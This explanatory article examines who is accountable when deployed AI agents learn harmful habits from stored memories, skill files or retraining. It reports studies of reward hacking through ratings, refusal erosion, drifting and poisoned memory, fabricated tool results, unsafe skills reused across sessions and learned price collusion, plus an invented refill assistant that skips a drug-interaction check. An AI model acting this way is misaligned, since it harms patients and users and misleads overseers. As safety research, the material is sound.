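# Accountability for harms caused by accumulated learned policies in AI systems

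## How a deployed AI system comes to act on experience

Accountability for learned behaviour is the question of who must answer for the harm when an AI system acts on something it learned from data or from use. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers all work on this question, because the answer depends both on how the system learned and on what people owe one another. Many deployed AI systems change as they work, because companies retrain them on records of past use or let them save notes from finished tasks and consult those notes on later ones. When such a system injures someone, it may have followed a rule that no person wrote and, sometimes, that no person had ever read.

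### Learned policies and written rules

A learned policy is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, which a system acquired from data or experience and nobody wrote as a rule. ("Policy" here has its machine-learning meaning of whatever leads from situations to actions, not an organisation's official policy.) If a bank's lending program refuses every applicant under 21 because a programmer typed in that condition, it is following a written rule. A program trained on the bank's past decisions might acquire a learned policy of refusing nearly all the same applicants, although nobody typed anything about age.

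According to *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), a conventional programmer writes the instructions that solve a problem, while a machine-learning developer gathers data that represent the problem and runs a training procedure that fits a mathematical model to them. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. This makes accidents harder to investigate. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), an essay by researchers at Stanford University, describes older artificial agents as in essence giant sets of "if/then" statements, so engineers had some hope of finding the code behind a fault. Inside a trained model they find mostly matrices of numbers. For such a system, the essay's answer to the question "Design or experience?"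 is, in most cases, both.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes about the same distinction. Under *Recital 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, the term "AI system" should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Act's definition, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 3 Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system whose behaviour stays fixed after release can still be an AI system, and one that goes on learning is also covered.

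### Three routes from experience to behaviour

Most of what a language model can do comes from training before release, when the developer fits the weights to a huge body of text and then adjusts them further. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build AI agents, describes the result as world knowledge and reasoning habits compressed into the weights. An agent is a language model connected to tools it can use to act, such as a browser or a database. The review also points out that a single set of weights has to serve millions of users with different histories and needs. A bad habit acquired in training therefore reaches every customer at once, but it is the same habit everywhere, and a tester can look for it before release.

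Periodic retraining changes the weights again after release, using data from use. Fernández Llorca and colleagues count this among the attractions of machine learning, since a system can keep improving throughout its life without a change of method. But retraining is expensive. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) notes that it requires training infrastructure and a fresh round of evaluation and safety testing for each update, and that it risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training wipes out older abilities. Many organisations cannot afford this, so the weights of a deployed agent seldom or never change. The repeated testing does help accountability, because it gives somebody an occasion to look at what the system has learned.

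Learning in place changes a system's behaviour without changing the model's weights. The system keeps stored lessons, which are memory entries, skill files or similar records drawn from past tasks, and feeds them back to the model when they seem relevant. A skill library is a collection of saved procedures that an agent can retrieve and reuse. Continual learning is change in a system's behaviour through use after its release, and includes both retraining and learning in place.

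How can behaviour change if the model does not? *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that writes and revises its own skill files, gives the answer as a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p(a \mid s, c)$$

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* when its memory holds the collection *M*. On the right, μ is the probability that the retrieval step picks a particular stored item *c*, and *p* is the probability that the frozen model takes action *a* given that item. The sum runs over everything in memory. The function *p* stays fixed, but adding one item to *M* can change what the agent does. In *Memento-Skills*, the agent's memory grew from five elementary skills, such as web search, to 41 after practice on one set of questions and 235 after practice on another.

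Stored lessons have features of both written rules and trained weights. A lesson is a piece of text, like a written rule, and *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) counts it as an advantage of such memory that people can inspect it, edit it and move it from one agent to another. But a lesson may have no human author, which makes it similar to a trained weight. It is also only part of the learned policy. The tendency to act comes from the lesson, the retrieval step and the model together, so a lesson that the system never retrieves does not affect its behaviour.

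### One cycle of learning in place

Tablan and colleagues show a full cycle unusually clearly. Their agent worked for a simulated bank. In each task it talked with a simulated customer, searched roughly 700 policy documents for the rules that applied, and changed entries in a database.

When the conversation ended, a program compared the database with the correct result and returned a verdict of right or wrong. In one version of the experiment, an agent that failed also received the list of actions it should have taken. In a separate turn, the same agent then reflected on the transcript and the feedback and wrote a single rule in the form "when this is the situation, then do that". If it had failed and received only the verdict, it could record what to avoid but could not state what would have been right. The rule went into the store with a title and a question a future agent might ask during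 a task. When the agent searched the store during a later request, the software matched the search against those questions and added the retrieved rule to the context the model used to choose its next action.

The researchers ran 97 tasks four times each, starting with an empty memory store. With verdicts alone, the Mistral Large agent's success rate on a single attempt rose to 1.6 times its rate without memory. With corrections, it rose to 2.6 times, and the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without memory. These results should be discounted somewhat because the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The tasks were also repeated, so the figures mostly measure how well an agent handles a request it has met before. In addition, the verdicts were always correct, and few workplaces can supply feedback that good.

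No human reviewed any of the lessons in this set-up. Software screened new entries for malicious or worthless content, merged duplicates and pruned old entries. It also generated lessons by generalizing from groups of related entries, so some lessons in the store did not come from any single episode.

Other designs vary the steps in ways that bear on who could later answer for the result. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the record of a task and labels it a success or a failure, with no correct answer to compare it with and no confirmation from outside the agent. The system then adds retrieved lessons to the system instruction, the standing directions that a model receives before the user's request. Developers normally put written rules there, so the lessons have much the same standing as those rules. Success rates on web-browsing tasks still rose,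 from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent with one of the models, which is why developers are interested. Microsoft's *EvoLib* reworks its stored lessons further. It merges similar lessons into more general ones and gives more weight to those that prove useful later. Each merger moves the text further from the events that gave rise to it.

A lesson can also spread to other models and tasks. In the transfer tests by Tablan and colleagues, two different models each did better when reading a store that the other had built. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that, within one agent, a shared memory may put a repair rule learned from one type of programming problem into the prompts for quite different types. *Memento-Skills*, by contrast, found that on its more varied set of questions, most of the skills the agent had refined in training never came up again in testing. How far a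 lesson spreads depends largely on what the retrieval step treats as similar, and similar wording is a poor guide to whether the same action is right.

### An invented example: the refill assistant

In this invented case, a clinic buys an AI assistant that handles requests for repeat prescriptions. The vendor built the assistant on another developer's language model and hosts the assistant's memory on its own servers. The clinic configures the assistant, which includes choosing the refills it may complete without a clinician's signature. Clinic staff rate each finished request, and the assistant learns from the ratings.

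Before approving a refill, the assistant normally checks a database for dangerous interactions with the patient's other medicines. One busy afternoon the database responds slowly, and the assistant completes an urgent request without waiting for it. The request clears in a minute and a member of staff gives it the top rating. After the same thing happens a few more times, the assistant saves the lesson that requests marked urgent go better without the drug-interaction check. Nobody at the company or the clinic wrote this lesson, and nobody reads it. Some weeks later, a patient who has started a new medicine sends an urgent refill request for an old one. The assistant retrieves the lesson, skips the check and approves the refill. The patient is injured by an interaction between the two drugs that the check would have caught.

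The formula from *Memento-Skills* shows how much one saved sentence can change an assistant's behaviour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model skips the check on 1 per cent of urgent requests without the lesson and 90 per cent with it, and that retrieval finds the lesson 80 per cent of the time. The assistant will then skip the check on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 72 per cent, of urgent requests, but anyone who tests the model without its memory will see a rate of only 1 per cent.

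The saved shortcut and the injured patient in the example are invented, but the setting is realistic enough. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the company checks prescriptions against a database of drug interactions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months into the pilot a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had already asked for a halt, citing side effects and drug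 interactions.

### The parties, and what it means to hold them accountable

Fernández Llorca and colleagues list many parties that may have contributed to a harmful AI product, including the people who collected and labelled the training data. For systems that learn in use, six roles matter most. Two of them, provider and deployer, are terms from the EU AI Act.

| Role | Meaning | In the refill example |
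|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying model | The company behind the language model |
| Provider | Develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name | The company that sells the assistant and hosts its memory |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system under its authority in professional activity | The clinic |
| Users who teach the system | Supply the feedback or corrections it learns from | The staff who rated the requests |
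| Auditor | Examines the system from outside | Whoever inspects the assistant and its memory |
| Injured person | Suffers the harm | The patient |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A company that trains a model and sells an assistant built on it is both model developer and provider, and a clinic that built its own assistant would be both provider and deployer. Users who teach the assistant are easy to overlook because they may not know they are doing so. For example, a receptionist who gives five stars for a quick refill is probably thinking about the queue rather than about teaching the assistant.

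"Accountable" has several meanings, and arguments about AI often switch between them. The narrowest is having to explain. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a licensing board. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The clinic and the seller can both owe such an explanation for the skipped check before anyone has decided whether either did wrong, but they can give a useful one only if somebody recorded what the assistant had learned.

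Blameworthiness is a moral matter and requires more. People who cause harm often have an excuse if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, what would happen, or if they had no real choice. The receptionist has a fair claim to the first excuse. It is harder to say whether the seller and the clinic do, because each could have looked in the memory and neither did. Some philosophers think that everyone may have a good excuse when a learning system causes harm, which would leave what they call a responsibility gap.

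Legal liability to pay compensation does not always follow blame. Under fault-based liability, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe it, the injured person must prove that the other side caused the damage intentionally or through negligence. Under strict liability, someone who runs a risky activity for their own purposes must compensate for harm resulting from that risk, even without proof that they were careless. So a court could order the seller of the refill assistant to compensate the patient even if every engineer there had been careful. It could also find the clinic's staff thoughtless but award the patient nothing, if the patient could not prove that the ratings led to the skipped check.

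## How accumulated experience produces harmful behaviour

Misevolution occurs when a self-improving agent becomes less safe through its own accumulated experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and found the problem in models that retrain themselves, agents that keep memories or write their own tools, and systems that rearrange their own workflow. It can occur without an attacker and, in agents with memory, without any change to the model's weights. In these agents, ratings may reward the wrong action, or a memory full of completed tasks may make the agent less likely to refuse requests. Repeated summarising can distort a sound lesson, and false information can enter the memory and stay there.

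### Shortcuts that earn good ratings

The refill assistant skipped a safety check because skipping it earned high ratings. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while failing to serve its purpose.

Ratings are a poor guide to safety partly because the users who are harmed most may be unable to give them. Someone sent to the emergency room for five hours over a panic attack can leave a one-star rating, while someone wrongly reassured who stays home with a heart attack may die before leaving one. The system's memory then collects many complaints about caution and few about false reassurance, so reassurance appears to work better.

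Shao and colleagues tested this with an AI health adviser. They gave it a memory in which reassuring the user had succeeded 99 per cent of the time and recommending an immediate emergency visit 1 per cent, where "success" meant a satisfaction score of at least 90. A user then wrote that they had been shot in the chest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested finding a comfortable place to rest, breathing deeply and drinking enough water, and cited the two success rates as its reason. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered a similar question by telling the user to call emergency services, and explained that safety must override satisfaction scores.

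The gunshot case was one of 40 in sales, customer service, medicine and finance that the researchers ran on seven models. In the run that human judges also checked, an automated judge marked 191 of the 280 answers unsafe. Without the memories, no model gave an unsafe answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 39 of its 40 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best with 14 failures, but six of those were in medicine. Finance produced the fewest failures, perhaps because several of its requests were plainly illegal and triggered the models' safety training.

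The researchers wrote these memories by hand, and few clinics would produce a record as lopsided as 99 to 1. The test therefore measures how an agent behaves once its memory is badly skewed, not how often that happens. In another experiment, they let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable through round 50 but sharply worse at round 60, so the good result at round 50 did not predict the next one. According to the logs, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request between those two tests and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. But the raters were also language models, and the only rater instructions included in the paper are to reward a sales agent for lying about its product, so the feedback may have been worse than real customers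 would give.

### Why refusals weaken

An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when every example in its memory is a harmless task done well. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 software-repair problems for three rounds and save what it learned. They tested it on 160 requests for malicious code before and after it built up this memory. The share it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, while the share for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The remaining quarter of requests in the second test led to neither a clear refusal nor a successful attack. With memory, the agent also solved 60 per cent of the repair problems, up from 46 per cent.

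The researchers put other self-improving systems through the same requests:

| What changed | System | Refusals before and after (%) | Attack success before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SE-Agent, on Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4 → 54.4 | 0.6 → 20.6 |
| Memory | AgentNet's memory, on Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3 → 11.9 | 53.1 → 75.0 |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 7-billion-parameter coding model | 31.3 → 0.6 | not reported |
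| Workflow | AFlow, on Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3 → 5.6 | 54.4 → 83.1 |

Absolute Zero trains itself on coding problems it invents, and the researchers found nothing harmful in those problems. AFlow arrived at a workflow that writes three drafts and picks one, but when the request was malicious, the most complete draft was often the most dangerous. Memory is therefore only one of the places where safety can decline.

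The memory result for SE-Agent has a possible flaw. The "before" test used a one-line instruction, while the "after" test added long passages of stored strategies and told the agent it could learn from them. Long inputs alone can make a model behave worse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the control that this comparison lacked in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents collect experience from harmless web and household tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. On all three sets of tests, all seven models carried out more of those requests than they did without that experience. On one set of browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 51 per cent when it built up its memory during use. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38 per cent, so the content of the lessons caused nearly all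 of the increase.

Harmless experience can produce harmful behaviour because going ahead is almost always right in a harmless task. A memory of such tasks therefore contains many examples of finishing and hardly any of stopping, and each example the model retrieves shows it another request being completed. Retrieving more examples at once made the agents less safe. Zhao and colleagues read through cases that had flipped from safe to unsafe and found that most involved either generic steps, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or steps that are fine in some settings and dangerous in others, such as lighting a flame.

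Part of the rise occurred because the agent became more competent, not necessarily more willing to do harm, although the difference hardly matters to the person harmed. In a minority of the flipped cases, the agent mainly learned the correct output format from its memory, so it completed a harmful task that it had previously failed to complete. Such cases made up 39 per cent of the flipped household cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

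Storing refusals as well as completed tasks limited the increase in unsafe behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much. In a deployed system, users would probably complain about these refusals, and their low ratings could push the agent back towards complying. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4.

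### What repeated summarising does to a lesson

A lesson can also start out correct and go wrong as the system rewrites it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mild spicy food. One summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and eventually the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. The paper calls this semantic drift, a change in what the stored facts mean. In procedural drift, an agent settles into a poor way of working, such as a convoluted workaround for a simple operation. In goal drift, accumulated bias in the memory moves the agent away from its original instructions.

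Lam and colleagues measure semantic drift after *T* updates as

$$\delta(M_T, K) = 1 - \mathrm{sim}\big(E(M_T), E(K)\big)$$

Here $M_T$ is the current memory, *K* is an accurate record of the facts, *E* turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and sim measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. This measure is convenient but crude, because "run the interaction check" and "do not run the interaction check" may get very similar lists.

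If each rewrite of the memory adds an error of at most ε, the total error after *T* rewrites can reach *T*ε. Lam and colleagues show that comparing the memory with an unaltered log every *N* rewrites would limit the error to roughly *N*ε. Their proof assumes that each comparison repairs nearly all the damage, which is the hard part, and they report no experiments. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of rewrites if the system discards the originals, because a stored mistake affects what it retrieves when writing the next summary. It also notes that the usual memory tests hardly measure this effect.

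Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured the effect of repeated rewriting. They chose 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. Each puzzle asks the solver to work out a rule from example grids. They had the model write lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, updating its memory after each one. By the tenth round, it could solve only about 53 per cent of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle. Both methods used the same correct solutions, so the damage must have come from the rewriting.

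The researchers' variations on the experiment help to locate the fault. In a longer run, the model solved 43.2 per cent of puzzles with ordinary rewriting, 64.0 per cent when it could add and delete entries but not edit them, and 76.6 per cent when the researchers kept the raw records of past puzzles. They traced the failures to lessons that lumped different tasks together, fitted only the examples already seen, or had lost the conditions under which they applied. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of memory methods, also lists the loss of conditions as a risk of merging memories.

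Losing a condition is especially dangerous when the lesson is about a safety step. Suppose the refill assistant first wrote a reasonable lesson that an urgent refill may skip the interaction check if a pharmacist has already done one by hand. After two merges, the lesson might be only that urgent refills may skip the check. Someone reading the final version could not tell that it had once been sound.

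Newer models also have this problem. Zhang and colleagues let four of them manage their own memories over 400 steps, and all four improved and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory, peaked at 80 and then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and then fell to 48, still above its score without memory. These scores measure puzzle-solving rather than safety, but the same process rewrites lessons about both. Skill libraries have a related maintenance problem called library drift.

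### Bad input that the system keeps

When a system only looks things up in a fixed set of documents, a wrong passage usually spoils one answer. Lam and colleagues point out that an agent that writes to its own memory can make the same error last. The agent may store something it made up or keep a fact that is no longer true, such as a list of medicines the patient has since stopped taking. In designs like ReasoningBank, where a model labels its own attempts as successes or failures, a wrong label can lead the model to save a mistaken lesson. Attackers can also plant false or harmful entries, which researchers call memory poisoning.

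A small test by Shao and colleagues suggests how these errors might compound. They gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool and made sure the tool did not work. An honest agent would have reported the failure. GPT-4.1 invented a result in 70 per cent of the tasks when it had a memory of earlier plans, compared with 60 per cent without it. For a Qwen model, the rate rose from 63.3 to 73.3 per cent. The increase was only three tasks for each model, too few to prove much. But if an agent saves an invented result as a success, later tasks will build on that result.

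Experience that suits one task can also cause harm when an agent reuses it elsewhere. In another of Shao and colleagues' cases, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from a customer database. It later used the tool on medical records, but the tool left in postcodes, ages and hospital departments, which someone could combine to identify a patient.

### From one unsafe success to later harm

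A skill file can hold a whole procedure, so it can carry an unsafe step from one task to the next. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings files to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent follows the saved skill and sets up the same leak.

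Such a skill does harm only if the agent writes the unsafe step into it, a later task triggers its retrieval, and the agent follows it. Mao and colleagues call these the authoring, retrieval and execution gates, and they built an experiment to observe each one separately, using 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each sequence, blocks of three malicious tasks alternated with blocks of three related harmless ones, and the last three tasks were harmless and took place in a new session. After every task the researchers wiped the conversation, the files and the running programs, and kept only the skill library, so any effect of earlier tasks on later behaviour had to come through the library.

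They tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with five methods for writing skills, and tested Hermes with its own built-in method as well, which makes 21 combinations. All of them ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results for Claude Code and Codex concern the software around the model and not Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills. In the new session 19 retrieved them, and 15 did harm. The table gives the share of the 75 harmless tasks in the new session in which two of the agents did something harmful:

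| Skill-writing method | Claude Code (%) | OpenClaw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.3 |
| EvoSkill | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| AutoSkill | 16.0 | 14.7 |
| SkillsVote | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| SkillClaw | 0 | 1.3 |
| SkillOpt | 0 | 0 |

EvoSkill carried harm forward on all four agents, at rates between 25.3 and 30.7 per cent. This may be because it writes skills in response to failures, and the experiment counted an agent's refusal of a malicious task as a failure. SkillOpt's results on OpenClaw show why the gates need separate checks. SkillOpt wrote sweeping unsafe skills that the agent never retrieved, so someone who inspected only the library would have called the system dangerous even though its behaviour looked safe.

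When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience was enough to make agents less safe, because the two teams tested agents on different requests. Zhao and colleagues ended with harmful requests, which harmless experience had made their agents readier to carry out. Every request in Mao and colleagues' new session was harmless, and an agent seldom did damage there unless it had learned a damaging procedure earlier. In two combinations that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, just three malicious tasks raised average harm from 16.0 to 35.3 per cent, and six more raised it only to 41.3.

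Learning made the agents more likely to complete malicious tasks in 17 of the 21 combinations, but it also improved their success on harmless tasks in 15, so performance figures would not have revealed the problem. Mao and colleagues propose a remedy, SafeEvolve, which cuts unsafe passages out of new skills and retires skills that later lead to harm. In tests on OpenClaw with two of the methods, it reduced the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.3 to 40.7 per cent. With a gentler version, the rate of harm was 5.3 per cent and success was 52.0 per cent.

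### What laboratory tasks can show

Laboratory experiments are good at establishing causes because researchers can run the same model with and without a memory, or erase everything except its skill library. Few companies could do that with a system in daily use. The experiments are strong evidence that stored experience can make an agent less safe, sometimes even when the experience itself is harmless.

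The experiments are much better evidence that accumulated experience can produce harmful behaviour than of how often it does so in practice. Half of the learning tasks in Mao and colleagues' sequences were malicious, which would be very unusual in a real office. The simulated users did not complain or sue, and no supervisor intervened. Language models also did most of the judging, though they agreed well with people in the samples that people checked. A deployed agent may have safeguards that the test agents lacked, such as limits on which records it can change, but it may also run for years and learn from thousands of people. Zhao and colleagues followed their agents for at most about 800 steps. The laboratory rates could therefore be too high or too low for any particular product, so they are not reliable forecasts. The published results still make it harder for a company to argue that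 such a failure was unforeseeable, which matters in negligence law.

### Tay and learned prices

Evidence from outside the laboratory is older and concerns simpler systems. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot aimed at young Americans and designed to learn from conversation. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it down. In *Learning from Tay's Introduction* (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, and he took full responsibility on its behalf for not foreseeing it. Nobody at Microsoft had written the offensive messages, but it is hard to tell how much of Tay's behaviour was learned, because it would also repeat phrases on request and some of its worst posts were repetitions.

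Pricing software is a clearer case of a learned policy. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing firms that left their prices to Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how well each action has paid off in each situation. Each program saw the prices from the previous round, chose a new price and updated its table according to the profit it made. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The researchers measured the outcome as

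$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

where π is the average profit per firm, $\pi_N$ the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi_M$ the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other lowered its price as well, and then both gradually went back up. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is how human cartels keep their members in line. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it, and no shop could experiment on its customers for that long.

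There is some field evidence from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that in areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both adopted the software. An earlier version of the study found that the rise began about a year after both had adopted it, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn. The researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They also couldn't inspect the software, so learned coordination is a plausible but unproven explanation.

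Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested agents built on GPT-4 that set prices for competing firms. In each round, an agent received recent market data and the plans and insights it had written down earlier. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents settled on prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents' notes included worries about starting a price war. An investigator can read such notes, whereas a Q-learning table contains no written reasons, but the reasons a model writes down are not always the real causes of its behaviour.

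## Who decides what a system keeps and what it must discard

Curation is deciding what a system may learn from, keep, reuse, correct and delete. It matters for accountability because an agent usually saves a harmful lesson some time before it hurts anyone, so someone could have removed it in the meantime. In the refill example, the shortcut stayed in memory for weeks because the provider's software saved lessons automatically and the clinic never asked to see them.

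Agents that write and keep their own skills have a poor record so far. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills curated by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points on SkillsBench, a set of tests for agent skills, while skills that agents wrote for themselves had an average benefit of zero. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, puts the average benefit of self-written skills at minus 1.3 points. Such skills have done better in settings such as computer games, where software can immediately check whether a skill works.

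### Eight stages, and who could decide at each

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviews 124 papers on skill libraries and divides the life of a skill into eight stages. The stages describe engineering choices but not who should make them. The last column of the table applies the stages to the parties in a commercial product.

| Stage | What someone has to decide | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
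| 1. Gathering evidence | Which events can justify a change, such as ratings or corrections | The provider, by choosing the signals; the deployer and users, by supplying them; a regulator, by forbidding some |
| 2. Proposing | What lesson to draw from the evidence | Usually the agent; a user could write the correction instead |
| 3. Verifying and admitting | Whether the lesson may enter the store | The agent, the provider's tests or a reviewer at the deployer |
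| 4. Organising and storing | Where the lesson goes and which agents share it | The provider; a deployer could insist on a separate store |
| 5. Retrieving and combining | Which lessons affect the next action | The agent, using the provider's search software |
| 6. Maintaining and repairing | What to merge, rewrite or retire | The agent or the provider; users, by reporting faults |
| 7. Distilling and transferring | Whether the lesson moves into model weights or to other customers | The provider or model developer; the deployer, if its contract requires consent |
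| 8. Governing | What history to keep and who can undo a change | The provider and deployer; a regulator, by setting requirements or ordering removal |

An agent more or less has to make the retrieval decision itself, because it happens in the middle of a task. Admission can wait, so somebody else can make that decision, and Li treats the line between proposed and admitted skills as the most important in the cycle. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build up skills over a series of tasks, found that once a wrong skill was admitted to the library, the error often carried over to later tasks.

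If the provider copies what a system learned at a clinic to other customers, or uses it to train a model, deleting the clinic's copy does not remove it from those customers' systems or from the model.

The provider controls the memory software, but the clinic knows which steps its clinicians regard as compulsory. A sensible contract would therefore give the clinic a veto over lessons that affect clinical steps. A regulator could specify which kinds of change need a person's approval, though it could hardly rule on individual lessons.

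### What it takes to get a lesson admitted

An admission gate is a test that a proposed lesson must pass before the agent can use it. Gates can greatly improve performance. Li reports that one system's pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 71.1 to 41.1 per cent when its developers removed the program that verified new skills.

*Memento-Skills* has an automatic gate that decides whether to keep a rewritten skill. After a failed task, a language model reads the record and picks the skill most likely to be at fault, and the system rewrites it. The system then invents a test case, runs the new version on it and has an AI judge score the result. If the new version fails, the system restores the old one. This is quick and will catch crude mistakes, but language models write the skill, create the test and score the result, so one blind spot could affect all three steps. The developers compared the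 full system with a version that never rewrites skills (66.0 against 52.3 per cent on one set of questions), but they did not measure how much the gate itself helps. They left testing whether a skill breaks something else along the way to future work.

Huang and Huang (2025), in *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs*, propose a stricter check on which skills a system keeps. Software extracts a candidate skill from a successful task and attaches conditions that must hold before and after the skill runs. A separate verifier replays the skill on new tasks, checks the conditions and varies the circumstances. The skill can enter the library only after the verifier saves the results and its own version number in an evidence bundle. The agent cannot alter the verifier or the stored evidence, so someone investigating an accident could rerun the original test and see why the skill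 passed.

This design is better for accountability, but it is still mostly a proposal. Huang and Huang present a small prototype in which each skill is a single tool call, and they give an evaluation plan but no measured results. They acknowledge that weak conditions let bad skills through and that very strict ones keep out useful skills.

The refill shortcut passes if the only condition is that the refill ends up complete, but it fails every time if the record must also contain the result of an interaction check. Whoever writes the conditions therefore decides what the system keeps, even if software then applies them thousands of times. In many products that person will be an engineer at the provider who has never worked in a clinic.

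### Retiring lessons by their results

Screening skills before they are added does not deal with those that turn out badly later. *Library Drift* is named after a problem that appears as skills accumulate, in which the agent performs worse than it would with no skills. This can happen even if every skill looks reasonable, because near-duplicates and outdated entries crowd out the useful ones.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested a remedy on 100 hard programming problems, using 60 for learning and holding back 40 for testing. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, stayed fixed for 100 rounds while the system wrote new skills from clusters of similar failures. Each skill *s* received a score:

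$$\hat{c}(s) = \frac{\text{successes}(s) - \text{failures}(s)}{\text{trials}(s)}$$

The system retired any skill that had at least 100 trials and a score of −0.10 or lower. It kept at most 50 active skills, dropping the lowest-scoring one to make room. It also followed a guidance document on how to write skills. The pass rate on the held-back problems rose from 0.258 at the start to an average of 0.584 over the last ten rounds.

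The researchers then ran eight ablations, each a version of the system with one thing changed. The gain in the table is the average pass rate over the last ten rounds minus the average over the first ten.

| Version | Gain | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | +0.328 | 50 |
| Writes skills but never uses them | +0.002 | 42 |
| Always uses the top search result | +0.077 | 42 |
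| No guidance on writing skills | +0.187 | 50 |
| Retires skills after 20 trials if the score is zero or lower | −0.019 | 2 |
| Does not merge similar failure patterns | +0.374 | 50 |
| Does not skip failures that existing skills cover | +0.363 | 50 |
| Allows 100 active skills | +0.317 | 100 |
| Rewrites the guidance every ten rounds | +0.372 | 50 |

The second and third rows show that skills helped only when they reached the model, and that letting the model decline a skill that did not fit was valuable. Guidance on how to write skills accounted for over two-fifths of the gain. Retiring skills too quickly removed the whole benefit. The researchers estimate that a score can be wrong by 0.44 after only 20 trials, so the system discarded good skills by chance until two were left. Doubling the limit on active skills hardly changed the average gain but made it much less predictable, with individual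 runs ranging from 0.172 to 0.440.

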